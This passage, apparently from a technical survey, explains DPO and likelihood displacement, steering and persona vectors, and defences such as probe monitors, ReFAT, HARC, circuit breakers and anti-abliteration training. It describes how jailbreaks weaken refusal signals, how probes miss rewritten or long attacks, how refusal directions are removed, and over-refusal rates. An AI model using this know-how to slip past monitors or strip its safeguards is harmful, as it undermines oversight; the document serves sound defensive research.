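$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

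The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the formula for people's choices gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x).$$

- $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected answers to the prompt *x*.
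- $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes that training has made to the log-probabilities of these two answers.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives to the whole answer. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability in the reference model, which stays fixed.
- β is the strength of the tie to the reference model.
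- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs in the dataset.

Each update in direct preference optimisation (DPO) pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, giving more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue.

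### How a chosen answer becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. Take β = 0.1. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Suppose that training then lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and the rejected answer's by 12. The margin is −2 − (−12) = 10, which β scales to 1, and the loss falls to −log σ(1) = 0.313. Other changes with the same margin give the same loss:

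| Change in chosen answer's log-probability | Change in rejected answer's log-probability | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +5 | −5 | 10 | 0.313 |
| −2 | −12 | 10 | 0.313 |
| −20 | −30 | 10 | 0.313 |

In the third row, the chosen answer is only about 14% as likely as it was before training (e⁻² ≈ 0.14), even though the loss has more than halved. Both answers have become less likely, so the lost probability must go to answers outside the pair, and the loss doesn't determine which ones.

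*Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains why the rejected answer can dominate training. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, the loss keeps falling whatever happens to the chosen answer. Logarithms add to the imbalance, because cutting a probability from 0.1 to 0.01 changes the margin as much as raising another from 0.1 to 1. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites nearly a dozen studies in which DPO tended to drive both probabilities towards zero, and looks for losses that avoid this.

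In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answer's probability. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They produced both kinds in a very simple setting, with one prompt per run and single-token answers. The probabilities below are averages over ten runs, each with a different prompt, and show the largest drop during training.

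| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" in other forms |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the gains went to variants of the chosen token. When they had similar meanings, some of the gains went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

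Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can raise the score of "Yes" more than that of "No", because the training cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that token. Training on a pair moves the activation in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. For example, if "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (3, −1) and "Yes" is (−3, 2), where the first entry represents negation, then subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (0, 2), which has no negation component. Moving the activation by this amount adds 2 to the score of "No" and 4 to the score of "Yes".

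### Training on refusals that reduced refusal

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two replies from the model and used a judge to label each one as refusing or complying. If one reply refused and the other complied, they marked the refusal as preferred. If both replies were of the same type, they used a reward model to choose the preferred one.

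The models already refused most of these prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both replies were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The usual trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop, because refusal was the only goal of the training.

Razin's team then looked for a way to predict which pairs cause displacement. Their theory points to the activations from which the model predicts each token of an answer. If $S_w$ is the sum of these activations over the chosen answer and $S_l$ the sum over the rejected one, the score is

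$$\text{CHES}=S_w\cdot S_l-\lVert S_w\rVert^2,$$

where CHES stands for centred hidden embedding similarity. With $S_w$ = (3, 1), a similar rejected answer at (4, 1) scores 13 − 10 = 3, while a dissimilar one at (−1, 3) scores 0 − 10 = −10.

The CHES score was tested by training models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, with the similarity between the two answers varying from set to set. The chosen answers lost more probability in sets with higher CHES scores, and gained probability in sets with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

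In the refusal data, pairs of two refusals or two complying replies tended to have the highest length-adjusted scores. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal instead of lowering it. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen answer also raised refusal, but by less. Pairs of two complying replies were as damaging as pairs of two refusals, so the problem was not simply that training had made some refusals less likely.

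### Can a pair be too well matched?

An ideal contrastive pair differs in only one attribute. Two refusals match closely but do not differ in the attribute that matters, so Razin's result does not count against pairing a refusal with a full answer, which was safer in the same experiment.

Close matching causes a problem in training that it doesn't cause in averaging. Whatever the two answers share cancels out in a difference of means, but in DPO, lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers the probability of whatever the chosen answer shares with it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) observed a related effect, in which a single training step on one pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the chosen one. This spillover could cause displacement when the rejected answer is similar too.

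A refusal and a partial answer with the same length and tone and similar wording might therefore be a good pair for finding a direction but a risky one for DPO. However, the number of edits did not predict displacement, so a pair that differs in only a few words should be safe if the model's activations clearly distinguish the two answers. Razin's team did not compare tightly and loosely matched pairs of refusals and answers, so this remains an inference.

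Pairs with high unadjusted CHES scores often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one, because the activations of different answers usually point in broadly similar directions and a longer answer adds more of them. The same length difference occurs when a one-line refusal is chosen over a six-paragraph answer, so longer refusals might reduce displacement as well as the length confound.

The harm extends beyond safety. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies attribute displacement to pairs of similar responses, though they measure similarity differently, and that DPO tends to lower performance in maths and reasoning. Few answers to a maths problem are correct, so probability that moves away from the chosen answer is likely to go to a wrong one.

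### Generating pairs with contrasting prompts

One way to avoid pairs that are too similar is to ask for two different answers. In an earlier method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model writes two replies to the same prompt and a model then judges which is better. The replies are often about equally good, so the label may be mostly noise. In one example, both replies helped a user insult someone publicly, yet the judging model clearly favoured one.

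Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, instead gave the model two versions of each prompt. For instance, one described the assistant's coming reply as harmless and the other described it as harmful. The reply to the first version became the chosen response, with no judge involved. They specified that the two prompts should make the replies differ as much as possible in the intended attribute, but should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible so that the replies do not differ in other ways.

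The researchers used about 40,000 conversations for each task and trained a preference model on the resulting pairs. They then compared its choices with those of people on 2,000 pairs of replies, where guessing would give 50%:

| Model that produced the pairs | Test | Labels from a judge (RLAIF) | Labels from the prompts (RLCD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Harmlessness | 35.6% | 52.4% |
| LLaMA-7B | Helpfulness | 60.6% | 64.4% |
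| LLaMA-30B | Harmlessness | 45.7% | 55.9% |
| LLaMA-30B | Helpfulness | 66.2% | 66.7% |

Labels from the prompts were better in every case, but on harmlessness they were not much better than guessing. The benefit was clearer in the final chat models, which the researchers trained by reinforcement learning. When the 7-billion-parameter model produced the pairs, GPT-4 judged the RLCD-trained model's reply less harmful than the RLAIF-trained model's in 84.8% of comparisons. With pairs from the 30-billion-parameter model, the figure was 60.3%, and GPT-4 preferred RLAIF for story outlines. Human raters still scored RLCD at least as high as RLAIF on every task.

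The advantage probably arose because small models are poor judges. When Yang and colleagues kept the contrasting replies but had the 7-billion-parameter model relabel them, the results were much worse. With the 30-billion-parameter model, relabelling made little difference on harmlessness. Current models are far better judges, so there is less reason now to label replies by their prompts alone. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that the "positive" reply is not always the better one, because a model may misunderstand its instructions or produce a poor reply by chance. Its method keeps the contrasting prompts but also has the model score the replies, then trains with DPO.

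### What changes inside the model

Preference training could erase an unwanted behaviour or leave it in place and stop the model from using it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied this in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, with 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. They focused on the MLPs, whose output is a sum over many small units:

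$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i.$$

Each unit has a key $k_i$, which determines when it is active, and a value $v_i$, which it then adds to the residual stream. The function *f* is close to zero when the dot product is negative. Lee's team found several units whose values made insults and obscenities more likely.

DPO lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 without removing the toxic units. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, but the activations arriving at the toxic units had changed. For example, if a toxic unit has the key (1, 0), the activation (0.5, 2) makes it active. Adding an offset of (−1, 0) gives (−0.5, 2), which leaves the unit almost inactive although its key and value are the same.

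The offset came from very small changes to many units in earlier layers. It was roughly the same for different prompts, so DPO had taught the model something much like a steering vector. Steering the model directly, by subtracting a toxicity direction from its activations, had a similar effect and lowered the score to 0.245. The toxic units remained after DPO, so a small change to the trained model was enough to restore the original toxicity. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's changes were so small and widespread because training penalises divergence from the reference model. Their evidence comes from one small model without chat training, and toxicity is a simpler behaviour than refusal.

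Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, discuss a mathematical reason for the resemblance, which they credit to Raina and colleagues (2025). For a choice between two next tokens, the difference in log-probability is

$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=h\cdot(e_w-e_l),$$

where *h* is the final activation and the *e*'s are the two tokens' vectors. The quickest way to widen the gap is to move *h* along $e_w - e_l$. If many pairs contrast the same two tokens, DPO pushes the activations in the same direction each time. Refusals and compliant answers often have standard openings, so refusal data may come fairly close to this case. For whole answers the equation holds only at the first token where they differ, and if that token varies between pairs, one fixed direction is a poorer approximation.

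Training may also strengthen features that merely accompany good answers. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, kept two Gemma 2 models fixed and trained a small network to turn sparse-autoencoder features up or down. They trained it on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model and corrects for length. They then switched off the network's control over one group of features at a time and measured how much the loss rose.

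| Features no longer adjusted | Loss, 2-billion-parameter model | Loss, 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Honesty, safety and ethics | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style and formatting | 5.12 | 3.21 |

The losses had started at 6.99 and 6.09. Switching off control over style features, such as lists, punctuation and markup, therefore undid more than half of the improvement in the smaller model and about a fifth in the larger one. Features for honesty, safety and ethics accounted for much less of the improvement in both. With the network in use, the larger model's score on school maths problems fell from 75.73% to zero. The network also acted at only one layer, and an automatic classifier sorted the features with only moderate accuracy in some checks. UltraFeedback covers general answer quality, so style may matter less in refusal data. Still, a loss based on pairs rewards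 any consistent difference, and refusals and full answers differ consistently in length and opening words.

Preference training can also affect how a model internally ranks its options. *The Value Axis* (2026) used DPO to train 50 models, each to prefer a particular word, and measured how the words ranked along an internal direction before and after training. This direction is unrelated to the axis that Che and Wu found for conflicts between values. The trained word ranked first more often than before in 44 of the models, and the average rise across all 50 was 15.2 percentage points. Training models to avoid a word had a smaller effect, raising how often it ranked last from 21.9% to 27.3%.

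### Safety in the first few words

A model that refuses usually does so from the first word of its reply, and safety training seems to have most of its effect there. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama 2's chat model began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

They then tested base models, which had received no safety training. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, and Gemma to 85.4%. When the researchers began each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Base models learn from ordinary text that people who begin by declining do not usually go on to help. Safety training can therefore achieve good test results by changing little more than the opening of a reply.

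Qi's team found signs that it does. They compared each chat model with its base model, token by token, on harmful answers. The two models' predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later. Once a reply had started without a refusal, the chat models often continued with harmful text.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example replies don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal almost never produces the beginning of a harmful answer, so it gets little training in stopping partway. Ordinary response pairs also lack examples of stopping partway, because each response either refuses from the start or complies throughout.

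These models date from 2023 and 2024, but later work shows the same pattern with DPO. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 rejected answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 when training proceeded in stages. Staged training also produced about three times as much total suppression in all three models tested. Depth therefore depends on how developers present the pairs as well as on the loss.

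A model that continues a harmful answer may still represent it as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template markers that open an assistant's turn partway through responses and read the activations there. Harmful and harmless responses became easier to tell apart at these markers as the response went on, while activations at ordinary words gave a much weaker signal. Zhao's team had similarly found that models could represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Shallow training therefore leaves the model with information about harmfulness that it does not use to refuse.

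### Vectors learned from preferences

Researchers can also use a preference loss to train a single steering vector, leaving the model's weights unchanged. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed this because contrastive activation addition assumes that a model's activations at an appended answer letter represent the chosen behaviour, which can be wrong. In one example, the researchers appended the letter for secretly keeping some buried gold and added that method's steering vector, but Llama 2 still advised against keeping the gold.

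Their method, BiPO, keeps the model fixed and looks for a vector *v* that makes whole written answers more or less likely. If $\Delta_T$ and $\Delta_O$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the target answer and the opposite answer when software adds *dv* to the activations, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(d\beta\,(\Delta_T-\Delta_O)\big).$$

Training sets *d* to 1 or −1 at random. When *d* is 1, training makes the target answer relatively more likely. When *d* is −1, the vector is subtracted and training favours the opposite answer. This trains one vector to work in both directions.

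On Llama 2 7B, BiPO changed the model's written answers about power, wealth and survival more than contrastive activation addition did. The vectors tested for side effects left general knowledge almost unchanged. A BiPO vector for answering harmful requests made the model answer 73% of them, while contrastive activation addition had no effect. Subtracting the BiPO vector lowered the success rate of one known attack from 16% to zero.

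BiPO did much worse in a broader test. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on AxBench, where a method has to work arbitrary concepts into otherwise normal replies. The paper compared BiPO with its own method, RePS, and with vectors trained only to imitate example replies. Scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
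|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.547 |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.269 |
| Vector trained by imitation | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.228 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | not tested |
| BiPO vector | 0.199 | 0.217 | not tested |

Wu and colleagues suspect that the reference model limits BiPO's performance. A programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is very improbable in the original model, and BiPO's loss discourages large departures from that model. RePS removes the reference model and gives extra weight to target answers that the original model finds unlikely. To steer away from a concept, it removes the activation's positive component along the vector instead of subtracting a fixed amount. The reference model's effect could also explain BiPO's better results on personas, if those answers were less improbable in the original model. Chat models already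 refuse some requests, so AxBench may understate how well BiPO would control refusal.

Later methods use preference data in other ways. *YaPO* (2026) learns a sparse vector of sparse-autoencoder features because BiPO's dense vectors can mix several concepts. *Why Steering Works* (2026) adds output quality to the preference training objective and reports a better balance between the two than a BiPO-style method in Gemma 2 9B. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) computes a vector from preference data without training.

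MetaSteer is closer to fine-tuning. It uses the DPO loss to train small additions to the model's attention weights, so the change in activations varies with the text. After one round of training on many concepts, it beat prompting on AxBench for concepts absent from its training in all six models tested, for example by 1.55 to 1.32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The model also receives the concept as part of its input, so MetaSteer may work partly by making the model better at following such instructions.

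### Persona vectors and preventative steering

A vector can also shape what a model learns from other training data. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automates finding directions for character traits. From a trait's name and description, a program writes prompts that bring out opposite behaviours. The researchers then take the difference in mean activations between responses with and without the trait. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

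The use of these directions during fine-tuning is new. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. For instance, training on wrong answers to maths problems made models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to invent facts. Subtracting the relevant vector after training reduced these traits but also made the models less capable.

Adding the vector during training worked better. Suppose fitting the bad data requires activations 3 units further along the "evil" direction. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights change to supply those 3 units. If the added vector supplies them instead, fitting the data requires little such change to the weights, and the shift disappears when the vector is removed. Anthropic compares this preventative steering to a vaccine. It largely kept the models from acquiring the traits, with little or no loss on MMLU.

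The vectors can also help select training data. The researchers measured how strongly training examples activated a vector and used this to predict how the examples would change a model. In a large collection of real conversations, training on the examples that most activated the sycophancy vector produced the most sycophantic models. Some of these examples looked innocent to people and to a judge model. A developer could screen preference pairs in a similar way before training. However, the experiments covered ordinary fine-tuning, and none of the seven traits studied was refusal.

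A vector found in a model's normal assistant role may not fit other roles. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) re-extracted trait vectors while models played different personas. The same trait, such as assertiveness, had a different direction under each persona, and the differences affected both steering and detection. In follow-up work on several open-weight models, Anthropic found a single direction linked to assistant-like behaviour. This direction could show when a model is leaving its usual role, which is when persona vectors from the assistant role are likely to be least reliable.

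## Using these directions to make models safer

Safeguards built on these directions differ in how much they depend on the person running the model. A detector protects a model only while the operator keeps the detector running. Safety training is stored in the weights, so it protects a downloaded model until someone changes them. Other methods are designed to keep such changes from removing that protection. Many tests of these safeguards use a fixed set of known attacks, so they provide little evidence of how well a safeguard would resist someone who knows how it works and adapts the attack to it.

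### Probes on a hosted model

To use a linear probe as a detector, researchers train it on activations from harmful and harmless requests to give high scores to the harmful ones and low scores to the rest. The score for each token is the dot product of the probe's weights with that token's activation, plus a constant. Latent Guard is a similar method.

Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

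#### Google DeepMind's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes for detecting cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training data includes "hard negatives", harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Without them, a probe might learn to flag anything about computer security.

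Long prompts caused the worst failures. A plain linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so harmless text can outweigh a short attack. Suppose 990 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each and a 10-token attack scores +5 each. The average is −0.94, so the probe lets the prompt through. If the probe instead averages over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, the score is +5. The researchers selected a probe that works roughly like this, but gives some tokens more weight than others. The table compares it with a plain linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge.

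| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
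| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The selected probe handled long prompts well, although its training data contained none. Training a probe directly on long prompts cost 22 times as much. One probe that looked only at the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

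Even a false alarm rate of 0.7% would produce 7,000 false alarms in a million ordinary coding requests, and real attacks are rare. Kramár's team therefore counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They also tried a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. The cascade made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

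This work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini products. But the selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model, given no information about the probe, had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

#### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic's system checks whether a conversation involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It checks the reply as well as the request because attackers had hidden questions in harmless-looking text and asked for answers in coded language.

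Training a probe to read a reply as the model writes it is harder because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the harmful part may begin halfway through. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one share the same opening, a simple training method would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that opening, even though it is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues give most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without much penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that a high score on one odd token isn't enough to stop a reply.

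When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, examines it. The system then combines the two scores, which helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Some of those exchanges may have been real attacks, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. An earlier Anthropic system had refused 0.38%. The new system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a version that ran a full classifier on every exchange.

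Anthropic then paid people to attack the system. This is closer to an adaptive attack than a fixed list of jailbreaks is, because people can change tactics when something fails. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, and no single method got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Testers had found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on an earlier two-stage system without a probe. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 1.7, so the test is too small to show that the probe improved security. The saving in compute is much clearer. Experts outside the paid programme had also used automated tools and considerable effort to break the earlier two-stage system completely.

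### Refusing without the refusal signal

Training can make refusals harder to bypass. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) observed that four quite different kinds of jailbreak all moved a model's activations away from the refusal direction. When they restored the activations along that direction to their usual level, the attacks largely stopped working.

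Their method, ReFAT, prepares a model to lose this signal. During part of the training, software suppresses the refusal direction while the model reads a harmful request, and the model still has to produce a refusal. It must therefore learn to rely on something else. Leaving out the averages over examples, the training loss is

$$-p\log\pi_{-r}(\text{refusal}\mid\text{harmful})-(1-p)\log\pi(\text{refusal}\mid\text{harmful})-\log\pi(\text{answer}\mid\text{harmless}),$$

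where π is the model's probability for a reply, $\pi_{-r}$ is the same probability with the refusal direction suppressed, and *p* is how often the suppression happens. The last term trains the model to keep answering harmless requests. Because the activations change as the model learns, the software keeps recomputing the direction. The finished model runs normally, with nothing suppressed, so the protection is part of the weights.

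Each cell below gives the result before and after ReFAT. The first three columns show how often an attack succeeded.

| Model | Meaningless text added to the request | Request rewritten by another model | Refusal direction suppressed | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.1% → 13.3% | 29.9% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 10.4% | 97.2% → 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.5% → 16.6% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 85.6% → 21.1% | 92.4% → 88.4% |
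| Gemma-7B | 61.4% → 11.6% | 38.4% → 8.8% | 92.8% → 18.8% | 89.2% → 88.7% |

MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.7 points. Ordinary refusal training on the same data hardly helped Llama against these three attacks, so the improvement seems to come from the suppression during training. ReFAT also needed about 1,700 times less computation than a method that searches for new attacks throughout training.

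The figures for harmless requests may be too favourable, because the training data included 150 other examples from XSTest. None of the attacks was designed specifically for ReFAT, and the one that suppressed the refusal direction closely resembled the model's training. Some attacks still succeeded by getting the model to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suspect that the refusal direction, which they computed from plainer requests, did not cover these cases well.

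*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes DeepRefusal, which addresses the shallowness of ordinary safety training by adding training on replies that already start harmfully. Suppressing the refusal direction too often during DeepRefusal training caused models to refuse too many harmless requests.

### Tying refusal to the recognition of harm

Chua and colleagues propose a training method, HARC, that is meant to close the gap between recognising harm and refusing by making the harmfulness and refusal directions active together.

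They found that jailbreaks exploit the gap in different ways. Asking the model to play an unrestricted character left the harm signal in place but weakened the refusal signal. Having another model reword the request weakened the harm signal instead. Disguising the request as computer code weakened both. In the first two attacks, both signals came back strongly once the model began its harmful reply, but too late to stop it. HARC therefore trains on activations from the reply as well as the request.

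For a harmful request, the loss at one layer is

$$\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities of the activations with the two directions and *m* is the level that both should reach. If *m* were 0.4 and a jailbreak gave 0.5 for harm but 0.1 for refusal, the loss would be 0 + 0.3, and training would raise only the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive value on either direction. A further term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to those of the original.

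Chua's team compared HARC with preference optimisation, using four kinds of jailbreak:

| Model | Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

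General ability stayed about the same with HARC. In Llama, DPO stopped slightly more jailbreaks than HARC but made the model refuse nearly half of the harmless requests. Using both methods reduced the jailbreak success rate to 1.5% in Llama. In Qwen, the rate with both methods was 26.0%, which was worse than with HARC alone, so combining them doesn't always help.

HARC did much less against requests disguised as code, reducing their success rate in Llama only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The method can only strengthen a harm signal that the model already has, and these prompts produce almost none. The researchers did not test an adaptive attack. They found that someone with access to the weights could undo HARC with a small amount of harmful training, possibly because it changes so little of the model. HARC is therefore better suited to hosted models, even though it is built into the weights.

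### Longer refusals

Standard refusals are short and similar, which may be why one direction can control so many of them. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, tried to spread the refusal signal by changing what refusals contain. They had GPT-4o write new refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines, and explains the ethical reasons. They fine-tuned three models on these and on 5,711 ordinary answers, then removed refusal from the original and retrained models.

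| Model | Original: refusal rate before and after removal | Retrained: refusal rate before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% → 20.7% | 100.0% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100.0% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100.0% → 96.7% |

The retraining lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Removing refusal afterwards damaged the retrained models more than it had damaged the original ones. In the retrained Llama, for example, MMLU fell by another 4.6 points and about a tenth of the replies became incoherent. This fits the idea that refusal had become harder to separate from the model's other abilities.

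However, the experiment has no control model trained on the same prompts with short refusals, so the extra safety training could explain part of the result. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence. When its models learned refusals with more varied opening words, the refusal signal spread over more directions, and removing a single direction had less effect. This happened even with harmless chemistry questions, so variety has an effect that doesn't depend on additional training about harm.

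The scoring may also favour the retrained models. The judge labelled replies safe or unsafe, so a vague overview or an incoherent reply could count as a refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. They adapted the attack to each retrained model by recomputing its refusal direction, but they removed only one direction at a time. Users would also have to read longer refusals.

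### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers act on the harmful answer instead of the decision to refuse. If an attack gets past the refusal and the model begins to write something harmful, circuit breakers are meant to change its activations so much that it can't continue. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) developed the method from their earlier work on representation engineering.

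They train the model on harmful text and on ordinary conversations. With *h* for an activation in the original model and *h′* for the same activation in the model being trained, the loss is

$$c_s\max\big(0,\cos(h,h')\big)_{\text{harmful}}+c_r\lVert h-h'\rVert_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

The first term makes the activations for harmful text perpendicular to what they were. If the original activation was (3, 4), moving it to (4, −3) brings this term to zero. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were, and $c_s$ and $c_r$ set the balance between the two. For models that already refuse well, the researchers train on harmful answers without the requests that led to them. Including the requests would activate the refusal mechanism, and the model would learn less about what to do once an attack had bypassed it.

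Across ten tests, nine of them attacks, the average rate of harmful compliance fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B. In some tests, the attacker manipulated activations directly. Scores for ordinary conversation hardly changed.

Later tests weakened these claims. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) improved one of the attacks and raised its success rate to 100%. The attack changes the vectors that represent the input instead of its words, which requires access to the model's internals. The result therefore matters more for downloaded models and may not carry over to hosted services, where users can only type prompts. In text-only tests by Chua and colleagues, circuit breakers reduced successful jailbreaks from 43.0% to 12.0% in Llama-3.1-8B but only from 63.2% to 50.9% in Qwen2.5-7B, with little or no extra over-refusal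 on XSTest in either model. The main doubt about circuit breakers is how well they work on new models and attacks.

### Re-tests on altered models

In the largest comparison of defences against refusal removal, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase (2026), in *INSEP*, trained seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They then tried five attacks, four of which permanently alter the weights. The overall score multiplies the share of harm avoided, the share of MMLU accuracy kept, and the lowest of three measures of reply quality (coherence, answering the question, and not refusing harmless requests), so a model that refuses everything scores zero.

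Checking how often a model refuses harmless requests guards against the common mistake of judging a defence only by how much it reduces harm. One defence brought harm almost to zero in a small Llama model, but the model also refused 86% of harmless requests. The defence would have ranked near the top in a test that measured only harm.

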